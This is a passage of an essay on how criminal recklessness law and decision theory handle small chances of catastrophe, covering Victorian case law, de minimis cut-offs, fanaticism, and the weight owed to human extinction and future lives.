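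The word "probable" caused difficulty in Victoria. The Attorney-General's Department traces the state's abandoned "more likely than not" rule to *Nuri*, a 1989 case about endangering life, and its end to *Faure*, the Russian roulette case. The change may have been smaller than this suggests, because in the passage quoted in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *The history of recklessness in Victoria*, the judges in *Nuri* required foresight of "probable consequences" and did not mention 50%. According to the Commission, the state's Court of Appeal warned in *Faure* against treating probability as an "odds on" chance or a percentage.

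In Russian roulette, if the player spins the cylinder before every pull, the chance that the gun fires at least once in three pulls is 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%. It passes 50% only on the fourth pull. If recklessness required death to be more likely than not, a man could plan to pull the trigger three times at somebody's head without being reckless about the death.

Prosecutors in Victoria later tried to replace "probable" with "possible" in the test for recklessness. An 18-year-old had kicked a man in the head during a street fight in Melbourne, causing life-threatening injuries. A jury acquitted him after the judge told them that recklessness required him to have foreseen serious injury as probable. The state's Director of Public Prosecutions took the legal question to Australia's highest court, the High Court, which kept "probable" by four votes to three in *Director of Public Prosecutions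 Reference No 1 of 2019* (2021).

The majority relied more on history than on principle. Three of its members reasoned that Victoria's parliament had accepted the test when it amended the relevant laws. In 1997, for example, two years after a leading decision confirmed the test, parliament raised the maximum sentence for recklessly causing serious injury from ten years to fifteen. Justice Edelman, who cast the fourth vote, thought foresight of a possibility was the better standard in principle, provided that taking the risk was also unreasonable. He kept the old test because of the later legislation and because it would be unfair to change the rule for people who had already acted. The other three judges would have adopted the "possible" test, so four of the seven thought it was sounder.

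Edelman illustrated the difference between the two tests with a driver who speeds along a quiet country road at midnight without headlights and seriously injures a pedestrian. The driver might escape conviction under the "probable" test, even though he had no good reason to drive that way, because he would not have expected to meet anybody. He would probably be guilty if foreseeing a possibility of harm were enough.

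In a report tabled on 28 May 2024, the Victorian Law Reform Commission recommended keeping the test. The Commission's *Recklessness laws should not change* reports "no compelling case for reform" and notes that most of the people consulted wanted to keep "probable". According to the Judicial College of Victoria, the Commission thought a possibility test would be too broad and worried that other changes might be complicated or unfair to young people and First Nations Australians.

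The meaning of "probable" matters for catastrophic risks. Few people would say that someone who knows of a 1% chance of death has foreseen a probable death, even if "probable" can mean less than 50%. In Victoria, he would therefore likely escape conviction for reckless murder, however many people he had endangered. In Colorado, the gravity of the harm could make up for its low probability.

### How little judges have said about benefits

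Judges have written much more about how large a risk must be than about what can justify it. The Attorney-General's Department knew of no reported case in which a plea of justification had succeeded, and the Victorian Law Reform Commission found no case law on how to decide whether a risk was justifiable. The Commission expected judges to ask what an ordinary, reasonable person would think.

Benefits may still be relevant when judges don't discuss them. Prosecutors rarely charge people who had good reasons for taking a risk, so in most cases that reach judges, the reasons were poor.

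The limited guidance comes mainly from examples at the extremes. In *Hall*, Bender borrowed Wechsler's example of a surgeon performing an operation that has a 75% chance of killing the patient. Singleton imagined someone who shoots at an attacking lion and hits the person he is trying to save. In both examples, the person in danger also stands to benefit, and doing nothing would probably be fatal. At the other extreme, Hall's own enjoyment was the only benefit to weigh against the danger to other people.

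Bender accepted that skiing involves high speeds and moments when a skier loses control, so he didn't treat all the dangers of the sport as unjustified. He objected to Hall skiing so fast and with so little control over a considerable distance. On this reasoning, the extra danger had to be justified by whatever Hall gained from skiing that way instead of safely. The pleasure of skiing in general could not justify it, because he could have had most of that pleasure by going more slowly.

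In its 2021 decision, the High Court of Australia also discussed a juggler who has performed for years without an accident and foresees a very remote chance that a club will hit a spectator. Prosecutors and Edelman agreed that he would not be reckless if one did. Prosecutors explained this partly by the "social utility" of juggling, but Edelman disliked the phrase because it suggested adding up overall welfare, as Jeremy Bentham did. He preferred to ask whether taking the risk was reasonable in the circumstances the juggler knew about. He also quoted a 1974 article by the legal writer Fisse, who thought foresight of a mere possibility should be enough for recklessness when the nature of a risk "does not warrant the taking of even slight chances".

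None of these examples involves exposing people to a risk of death without their consent for the sake of a very large but uncertain public benefit. A defendant who claimed such a benefit could cite the example of the surgeon, but prosecutors could reply that the surgeon's patient had no safer option.

### A 1% and a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone

No court has decided a case in which someone knowingly risked killing all eight billion people alive, so we have to extrapolate. A fixed minimum probability of 5% for recklessness would excuse both a 1% risk and a one-in-a-million risk, although the 1% risk is ten thousand times as likely to end in disaster.

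Under *Hall*, a 1% chance of killing everyone would almost certainly be substantial, since Singleton thought 0.1% might be enough when the danger was a single death or serious injury. The court would then consider why the person took the risk. If he took it to win a bet, his defence would be as poor as Hall's. If he took it to cure most disease, a jury would have to decide whether the cure was worth the risk, with very little case law to guide it.

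The one-in-a-million gamble is harder to judge because it depends on whether magnitude includes the number of victims. If it does, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette amounts to a sixth of an expected death, so the gamble is 48,000 times worse by that measure. If magnitude refers only to the gravity of a death, the gamble is a one-in-a-million chance of killing another person, and a jury could easily find the risk insubstantial.

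| Chance of killing everyone | Expected deaths | Fixed 5% minimum | *Hall*, if numbers don't count | *Hall*, if numbers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | Not substantial | Probably substantial | Substantial |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | Not substantial | Probably not substantial | Arguably substantial |

The wording of the offences does not settle whether a small chance of many deaths is a more substantial risk than the same chance of one. Colorado's manslaughter statute refers to a person who recklessly causes "the death of another person". The Utah Code's *Reckless endangerment* (2022) does not require anyone to die, so prosecutors could use it before a disaster, but it too refers to a risk to "another individual". Prosecutors usually take account of numbers afterwards, by bringing a separate charge for each victim. In the Australian case *Crabbe*, a jury convicted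 a man on five counts of murder after he drove a truck into a motel bar and killed five people. Separate charges reflect how many people died, but they do not settle how a court should compare the risks.

A jury has good reason to count the potential victims, at least when deciding whether the risk was justified. A defendant who justifies a gamble by citing the millions of lives a cure would save is asking the jury to count the people who would benefit. It would be inconsistent to count them but treat the possible loss of eight billion people as a single death.

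Ignoring how many people might die also leads to odd comparisons between risks. Suppose a manufacturer sells a product that gives each of eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying. About 8,000 people will die, and at least one death is practically certain. Someone who takes a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone creates the same risk for each individual and the same number of expected deaths, but has a 99.9999% chance of killing nobody. If a court considers only how likely each of them was to cause "the death of another person", the manufacturer's risk looks about a million times greater, even though only the other person risked ending humanity.

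## Can a tiny chance of an enormous loss be ignored?

People call both a 1% chance and a one-in-a-trillion chance "small", although 1% is ten billion times as large. Almost everyone who thinks about a 1% chance of death takes it seriously. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person can ignore a one-in-a-trillion chance, however bad the outcome would be.

### Ordinary risks and minute ones

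The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family whose taxi reaches a canal bridge as it starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks any sane passenger would refuse. But he would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing them (one in a million trillion trillion), because crossing a street is far more dangerous.

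Some people treat a 1% risk as if it were zero. *In defence of fanaticism*, by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, cites a study in which many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another study, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Wilkinson thinks this is clearly foolish.

Expected value is calculated the same way for small probabilities and for tiny ones. In an example from the online introduction *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Charity A will certainly save one life and Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. B saves ten lives in expectation, and many donors would at least consider it. Charity Z has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives, which is also ten in expectation, but a donor who chooses Z over A lets somebody die and will almost certainly save nobody.

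A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone amounts to 0.008 expected deaths if only people now alive count. By that measure it is as bad as a 0.8% chance of killing one person, which nobody may take for fun. Anyone who thinks the trillion-to-one chance is too small to matter has to reject this comparison. If future people count too, the same chance amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, using Bostrom's estimate, cited by Häggström, that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth.

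### The case for a cut-off

The idea of ignoring tiny chances began with a gambling puzzle, the St. Petersburg game. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins 2ⁿ dollars, where *n* is the number of flips. The expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no limit. Yet few people would pay much to play, since the chance of winning more than $1,000 is only 1 in 512. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the game, concluded that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected", in a passage that Petra Kosonen (2022) quotes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, her Oxford thesis.

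Later writers suggested figures for the probability below which a risk can be ignored. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains that this was roughly the chance that a man of fifty-six would die within a day, which a healthy man of that age disregards. His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. According to Kosonen, this was the difference between the daily chances of death at the ages of 47 and 37, which Condorcet thought would not worry anyone. In 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks reasonable people may choose different cut-offs. Even Buffon's figure is a hundred times smaller than 1%, so none of these proposals would excuse someone who took a 1% chance of killing everyone.

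Buffon's argument shows that people ignore such chances, but not that they are right to. Monton gives a better argument, which is that people live only once, and not for long enough to expect a one-in-a-quadrillion gamble to pay off. He is answering a common reason for maximising expected value, which is that a person's average winnings will probably be close to it over a long enough series of gambles. Wilkinson accepts that Monton's argument has some force when people are gambling with their own lives. He finds it less convincing in morality, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and if enough of them take such gambles, the rare result may occur.

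The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that since people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and nobody can measure probabilities with infinite precision, people may also ignore outcomes within some margin above zero. Wilkinson objects that if every rule needs a margin, the rule about the margin needs one too. If people may ignore anything below some small probability *ε*, they may also ignore anything below 2*ε*, then 3*ε*, and eventually everything. This objection works against a fixed margin, but Smith lets the margin vary from one decision to another.

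Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason for ignoring tiny chances. It argues that evidence is often too coarse to give very improbable outcomes a definite probability. This is a sensible warning about figures like 10⁻²⁰. But if the evidence is too coarse to distinguish one in a trillion from zero, it may also be too coarse to distinguish one in a trillion from one in a million, and the calculation behind the one-in-a-trillion figure could be wrong.

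Risk analysts have a practical version of the idea, the de minimis principle, under which risks below some very small probability may be ignored. It is appealing because nobody could get through a day while investigating every remote way their actions might lead to disaster. Häggström suspects that whenever he crosses a street, he has a greater than 10⁻³⁰ chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. In 1914, a wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo helped to start a world war.

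### Drawing the line and dividing the outcomes

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that the principle has no place in a theory of rational choice. They first object that any exact figure is arbitrary, which is also true of a legal minimum. They take this objection from the philosopher Martin Peterson, who answers that the limit is vague, so some risks are clearly negligible and others clearly are not, even if nobody can say exactly where one group ends.

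Making the cut-off vague does not explain why so much should depend on it. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million. One machine has a chance just below this of killing everyone alive, and a second has a chance just above it of killing one person. Someone who applies the cut-off must prefer to run the first machine, although the expected number of deaths is nearly 8,000 for the first and about one millionth for the second. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) discuss this kind of result in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* and do not think the view behind it is tenable.

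Some versions of the de minimis principle avoid this problem by basing the limit on expected harm. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would then be far too serious to ignore. But these versions give up the principle's original aim, which was to dismiss improbable outcomes however bad they are.

Whether a risk falls below a probability cut-off also depends on how finely people divide the possible outcomes. A pack of 52 cards can fall in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Each order is improbable enough to ignore, yet every shuffle produces one of them. Dividing outcomes this way could hide a serious danger. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and its managers list a million equally likely ways it could happen. Each has a chance of one in 100 million, far below Buffon's cut-off, so the managers could dismiss every item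 and declare the project safe.

One remedy is to group together all outcomes that are equally good or bad. Beckstead and Thomas describe a more careful version, which they call tail discounting. It involves ranking the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the extremes at both ends except to break ties. An outcome falls in the bad tail only if the total chance of anything that bad or worse is below the cut-off. The managers could no longer hide the 1%, because they would have to add up the chances of every route to extinction before comparing the total with the cut-off.

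Tail discounting still leads to odd choices over time. Suppose someone signs a contract that obliges him to take a 1% chance of death if a one-in-10,000 event happens. His overall chance of dying this way is one in a million, so by Buffon's standard he should ignore it and pay nothing to have the clause removed. If the event happens, he faces a 1% chance of death and would pay a great deal to escape it. Kosonen shows that people who discount small probabilities can face a sequence of offers in which they end up paying for something they could have kept for free. She considers this one of the hardest problems for such views.

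Lundgren and Stefánsson have a simpler objection to ignoring small risks completely. In their example, two playground paints are identical except that one contains a chemical with a minute chance of causing cancer in children who have a very rare condition. If that risk is below the cut-off, an analyst who ranks the paints by health risk has to call them equally good, even though the paint without the chemical is clearly better. Using small risks only to break ties solves this case, but it doesn't help if the safer paint costs a penny more, because the difference in price breaks the tie before the risk is considered.

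Martin Smith (not Nicholas Smith) proposes ignoring risks that are sufficiently *abnormal*, rather than sufficiently improbable. This seems to solve the problem of the cards, since no order of a shuffled pack is abnormal. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three objections to his theory in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, and Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Abnormality seems hard to apply to human extinction, because an unprecedented event is abnormal in every respect, whether or not it is likely.

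### How ignored risks add up

Buffon's man of fifty-six can safely ignore his chance of dying today, but he would be foolish not to make a will, because even if his daily chance of death never rose, he would have about a 30% chance of dying within ten years.

Risks also add up across people, as they did for the manufacturer whose product gave everyone alive a small chance of dying. If that chance were just under one in 10,000, everyone who applied Buffon's cut-off to their own risk would ignore it, and nearly 800,000 people would die. Lundgren and Stefánsson use this kind of case to pose a dilemma for the de minimis principle. If officials apply it locally, to one town or one chemical at a time, they may treat a practically certain death as negligible. If they apply it globally, they have to know about every other risk people face now or will face later, including risks from chemicals that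 nobody has yet introduced, although the principle was supposed to spare them that work.

Some risk analysts still defend the de minimis principle. Terje Aven and a colleague, Seif, defended it as a useful perspective for handling risk in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* A rough cut-off may well be useful for deciding what to investigate first, but it is much less suitable for showing that a danger is acceptable.

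Derek Parfit described the general problem of a theory under which each person does better by its standards but everyone together does worse. Kosonen applies it to small probabilities with the example of an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many separate defence systems could fire at it at a small cost, but each has only a tiny chance of success. Suppose there are a million systems, each with a one-in-100,000 chance. If all of them fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.995%. If every operator ignores chances this small, none of them fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

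An obvious reply is to judge policies instead of single acts. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022), who thinks accumulation is the biggest objection to discounting small probabilities, suggests ignoring the improbable outcomes of a whole policy. The asteroid operators would then ask what would happen if they all fired. Kosonen points out that whether one operator should fire would then depend on how many others had the same choice, even if they were far away and he could not affect what they did. This seems acceptable when they are all trying to prevent the same disaster, but less so when their choices are unrelated.

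Häggström applies the point about accumulation to artificial intelligence. He discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said in 2023 that he would accept at most a 2% chance of human extinction from AI and called this limit his "Faust parameter". Aaronson argued that other dangers threaten humanity anyway and that AI might help to prevent them. Häggström warns against using such a figure to approve each new AI model separately, because every company could claim the same allowance for every release.

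If each release has a 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance that humanity survives *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ.

| Releases | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 34 | 49.7% |
| 35 | 50.7% |
| 100 | 87% |

Extinction becomes more likely than not at the 35th release. To keep the total chance at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

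The calculation assumes that each release adds a new 2% risk even if all the earlier ones went well. But the risks may share a cause. If everything depended on whether one widely used safety method worked, and there was a 2% chance that it didn't, 35 releases might carry little more total risk than the first. A run of safe releases would also be some evidence that the next would be safe, unless the new models were much more capable than the old ones. The exact number 35 therefore means little, but Häggström's warning doesn't depend on it. Aaronson's 2% was a limit for continued AI development as a whole, and anyone who applies it to each release accepts a much larger total risk unless the risks overlap almost completely.

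The objection that small risks add up is weaker against a cut-off as low as Monton's. Someone would have to take a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance about 1.4 quadrillion times before disaster became more likely than not. If everyone now alive gambled with humanity at those odds once a day, reaching that point would take about 475 years.

### Pascal's mugging

If people may not ignore tiny chances, they risk giving them too much weight. In Pascal's mugging, which Kosonen takes from Bostrom and earlier informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, a stranger asks for a little money and promises in return to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in the Seventh Dimension.

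Suppose the money is worth one happy day to the victim, who thinks there is a one-in-10¹⁵ chance that the stranger is telling the truth. The expected gain from paying is

10⁻¹⁵ × 10¹⁸ = 1,000 happy days,

so by expected value the victim should hand over the money. If he thinks the chance is only one in 10²⁰, the expected gain is a hundredth of a day and he should refuse. But the stranger can then promise 10²³ days, which brings the expected gain back to 1,000. The victim can resist if he finds each larger promise proportionately harder to believe. If his doubts grow more slowly than the promises, some promise will be large enough to make him pay.

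Pascal's mugging is named after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it worth believing in God. The mugger only has to promise a finite reward, or he could instead threaten, for example, to torture 10¹⁸ people unless he gets the money.

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough value outweighs any certain modest value. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) also defines it for losses: for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

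If we count only the deaths of people now alive, a disaster can kill at most about eight billion people. A chance of extinction smaller than one in eight billion therefore amounts to less than one expected death and can't outweigh one certain death. A fanatical result about extinction requires much larger stakes, usually the lives of future people. Häggström notes that on some of Bostrom's estimates, which assume that humanity spreads through space or lives on in computers, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction amounts to trillions of expected deaths or more. He says that taking this literally would make it impractical to cross the street.

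### The devil's trades

Fanaticism is harder to reject than it seems, as Beckstead and Thomas show with a story about someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 0.999 probability of working. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², or about 99.8%, and keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

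| Trades accepted | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade seems well worth making, since it offers a tenfold gain for a 0.1% reduction in the chance of getting it. But a person who accepts all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life for a tiny chance of a much longer one, and will almost certainly die that night.

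There are only three possible responses. The first is to say that some trade was not worth making, however many years the devil offered. Beckstead and Thomas call such theories "timid". The second is to accept that the last ticket is better than the first. They call theories that allow this for any sure gain and any tiny chance "reckless". The third is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

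Beckstead and Thomas use "reckless" as a technical term for a way of ranking gambles. It doesn't imply blame, or that anyone has endangered other people or lacked good reasons. For losses, the term can suggest the opposite of its everyday meaning, because a "negatively reckless" person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently longer period of it. Most people would call that absurdly cautious. Recklessness in this sense is nearly the same as fanaticism, which is the less confusing word.

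None of the three options is comfortable. A timid theory might put an upper limit on how valuable extra years of life can be. Suppose ten billion happy years come very close to that limit, and someone must choose between two coin-toss bets. In the first, heads brings ten billion happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. In the second, heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. On this theory, the first bet could be better because the extra second of misery would outweigh the extra happy years, even though the two are equally likely.

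Fanatical theories have problems of their own. If even a tiny chance of a long enough finite life is better than any certain lifespan, the same chance of living for ever must be better too. A fanatic would then give up any finite benefit for the slightest chance of an infinite one. Beckstead and Thomas also show that such theories conflict with at least one very plausible rule about comparing gambles. For example, in the St. Petersburg game with prizes measured in value instead of dollars, the gamble seems better than every prize it could pay, so the player would trade whatever he won for a fresh gamble.

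### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. In his main example, a donor can spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain. The donor could instead fund research with a tiny chance of eventually allowing infinitely many happy lives in computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. Wilkinson admits that his intuition is against funding the research, but he doesn't trust intuitions about tiny probabilities, partly because of the people who treat 1% as zero. He also cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict when a fingerprint match has a one-in-100 chance of being false as when the chance is one in a million.

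Wilkinson's first positive argument resembles the devil's trades. A 0.999999 probability of saving 10¹⁰ people seems better than saving one person for certain, and a slightly smaller probability of saving vastly more people seems better still. If every such step is an improvement, a tiny chance of saving enough people is better than saving one for certain. Wilkinson concedes that an opponent may deny that every step is an improvement and consider this only a minor drawback.

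His stronger arguments concern events that nobody can affect. If value has an upper limit, how much good an act does may depend on how close the world already is to that limit. A donor might then have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt before choosing between two charities. Beckstead and Thomas similarly argue that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people could hardly become trivial because things went well long ago in a distant galaxy.

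The principle behind these arguments also causes trouble. *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains this with two games. In one, someone flips a dime until it lands heads and creates 2ⁿ happy lives, where *n* is the number of flips. The other has the same odds but creates one life fewer for each result, so it is worse. If distant events don't matter to our choices, playing the better game on both Earth and a faraway planet must be better than playing the worse game on both. But a penny flip can link the two worse games by deciding which planet gets one life and which gets 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. Together the planets get 2 × 2ⁿ lives, exactly as many as two of the better games create for the same *n*.

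Two principles that sound obvious therefore conflict, at least for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. The first is that better prizes at the same odds make a better gamble, and the second is that distant events beyond our influence don't matter. Supporters of fanaticism can restrict the second principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, where this example does not arise. But the principle is then less secure than it seemed, and Kosonen quotes Russell as saying that the conflict looked like "very bad news" for the second principle.

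Permissivism is a position between fanaticism and its denial. It holds that some gambles are not comparable, so reason neither requires the donor to fund the positronium research nor forbids it. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the paper argues that opponents of fanaticism should prefer this view. That conclusion may be the most that these arguments support, but it gives little guidance to somebody whose gamble would expose other people to the risk.

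### The same cut-off for gains and losses

A cut-off on probability applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. Suppose an experiment will almost certainly lead to a better battery. It also has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing everyone and an equal chance of leading to 10³⁰ additional happy lives. A scientist who ignores chances that small should consider only the battery. If she ignores the chance of extinction but counts the equally improbable lives, she is excluding extinction because it is bad, not because it is improbable. She then adds 10¹⁸ expected lives to the benefits and nothing to the harms.

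The same applies to someone who opposes the experiment because of the one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction. He cannot dismiss the possible 10³⁰ lives as a fantasy merely because they are improbable, since extinction is just as improbable. He may give them less weight for other reasons, such as thinking that killing people is much worse than failing to create them. But this is a judgement about the value of the outcomes and does not support using different probability cut-offs for the two outcomes.

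A limit on value, unlike a cut-off on probability, can apply to benefits without applying to harms. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of happy life become less valuable as they add up, but they find it even less plausible that extra years of suffering become less bad. Someone who limits only the value of benefits could consistently take a tiny chance of a vast disaster seriously while refusing to chase a tiny chance of a vast reward. That person would have to be extremely cautious, because a sufficiently terrible outcome would outweigh any benefit, no matter how small the probability of that outcome.

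Kosonen tells a story that shows where the opposite attitude can lead. Satan offers Pascal an unimaginably small chance of creating a vast number of happy planets, but if the gamble fails, everyone on Earth will suffer fifty years of agony. Pascal accepts because the expected value is enormous. He loses, but still thinks he made the right choice and looks forward to accepting the same offer again fifty years later.

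Whether a risk falls below the cut-off also depends on which probability is compared with it. The chance of a disaster may be 1% while the chance that any one person's action will prevent it is one in a billion. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that views that rule out efforts to protect the long-term future tend also to rule out fastening a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. If a person may ignore a danger because his own action is so unlikely to prevent it, each of the thousands of people who help to create the danger may ignore it too.

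## How much worse is extinction than a disaster that many survive?

A disaster that killed 99% of the eight billion people alive would cause 7.92 billion deaths. Extinction would cause 80 million more. Someone who counts only deaths should therefore consider extinction about 1% worse. Many philosophers consider it vastly worse, because it would also prevent the existence of any descendants the survivors could have had.

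### Parfit's three outcomes

The least disputed part of the harm is the death of people now alive. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström calls that "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on", though he doesn't think the calculation alone proves that nobody may take the risk.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to say the greater difference was between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should remain habitable for at least another billion years.

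Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because extinction prevents an enormous amount of happiness. The second group sees little value in a sum of happiness but cares about science, art and progress towards a just world. They would expect the greatest achievements in these areas to come in future centuries, so they can agree with Parfit without thinking that twice as many people would make the future twice as good.

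The loss of the past may also make extinction worse. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper on how extinction risk affects people's patience, includes human history and heritage in the loss. When people die at different times, others are left to remember them, carry on their work and raise children, but extinction would leave no one to do so.

All this assumes that the survivors of the lesser war would recover. If they never rebuilt civilisation, most of what Parfit feared losing would be lost anyway. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) therefore uses a broader category than extinction. An existential catastrophe either brings a premature end to Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. A collapse with millions of survivors would qualify if it were permanent.

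### Ten thousand trillion future people

Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future people is his most cautious estimate of that potential. It assumes that a billion people could live on Earth sustainably for another billion years, or 10¹⁸ years of life in all, and that each person lives for a hundred. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction then costs

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰,

or ten billion expected lives. By this measure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worse than a war that is certain to kill 99% of humanity, provided that the survivors recover.

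His other estimates are far larger. If humanity spreads through space, he estimates that at least 10³⁴ years of biological human life are possible. If future minds run mainly on computers, the figure is 10⁵⁴ years, or about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

These calculations rest on ethical assumptions as well as physical ones. Bostrom assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it occurs or on whether the person already exists. He calls this a simplification. Someone who thinks future people's existence matters could still hold that each further period in which humanity flourishes adds less than the last, or that benefits count for less the later they come. Either view would shrink the total, though Beckstead rejects both in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*.

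Häggström sees much merit in counting future lives, but he has come to regard it as an impractical detour in arguments about AI. He asks why anyone should argue about people a million years from now if AI threatens to kill everyone on Earth by 2030.

### Do people who never exist lose anything?

Almost all of the ten billion expected lives are lives that would never begin, not deaths. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction is, on this view, terrible for the eight billion people it kills, but the absence of later generations adds no further harm.

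Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, mentions a closely related position, neutrality, which gives no weight to creating happy people. He notes that it may succeed even against arguments that appeal to astronomical numbers of future lives. If adding one happy life has no value in itself, adding 10⁵² of them has none either.

The person-affecting view still counts harm to some people who are not yet born. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, killing and injuring thousands of people who would have been born whether or not he had checked it. He has made things worse for them. Extinction is different because it prevents future people from existing.

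Parfit's main objection to the view is that many choices affect who is born. Suppose a country adopts a risky energy policy that causes a catastrophe several centuries later. The policy also changes where people live, whom they marry and when they have children, so the victims would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living until the catastrophe, the policy was not worse for them. Parfit thinks there must still be a moral objection to the policy, but it can't be that the policy made particular people worse off.

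Simply adding up the value of all lives implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than many billions of people with an extremely high quality of life. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that would avoid it and also explain what is wrong with the risky policy, but admitted he hadn't found one.

The disagreement can affect real decisions. McMahan (1986) compared nuclear war with Soviet domination in an essay on nuclear deterrence. He thought it implausible to argue against deterrence just because being "red" was better than being dead. His stronger argument also considered future generations and rested on the assumption that ensuring their existence is of the utmost moral importance.

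### Why there may be far fewer future people

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully. He objects that Bostrom's figure describes how many people could ever live on Earth if nothing went wrong. Even if humanity survives the risk taken today, it may die out from some other cause long before a billion years pass.

Suppose there are a billion lives in each century and the chance of extinction in every century is *r*. The expected number of future lives is then about

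10⁹ × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

The expected number of future lives is only 4 billion if *r* is 20%, about 100 billion if *r* is 1%, and a trillion if *r* is 0.1%. Several prominent estimates put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%. The people most worried about extinction therefore have reason to expect the fewest future lives, unless they think the danger will pass.

Low birth rates may reduce the number further. Thorstad cites projections by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. Each generation would then be smaller than the one before, and only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. He acknowledges that these long-range projections could be wrong. Groups with high birth rates might come to make up more of the population, or technology might make it easier to raise children, though he doubts that either will reverse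 the decline.

Thorstad also criticises Bostrom for describing a reduction of one millionth of a percentage point in extinction risk as tiny. To have even that small a chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to bring its extinction risk below about two in a million per century. This is a good objection to optimistic claims about what a donor can achieve, but a weaker excuse for creating a new danger, because extinction today would remove every later century at once.

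The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, doubts that these corrections seriously weaken the case for reducing the risk. Their weak point is that they assume *r* stays constant. If there is a 1% chance that humanity soon becomes almost safe from extinction and 10¹⁶ more people live as a result, that possibility alone contributes 10¹⁴ expected lives. Estimates of the future therefore depend heavily on fairly unlikely scenarios, and anyone who relies on still less likely ones comes close to fanaticism.

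### What people think when asked

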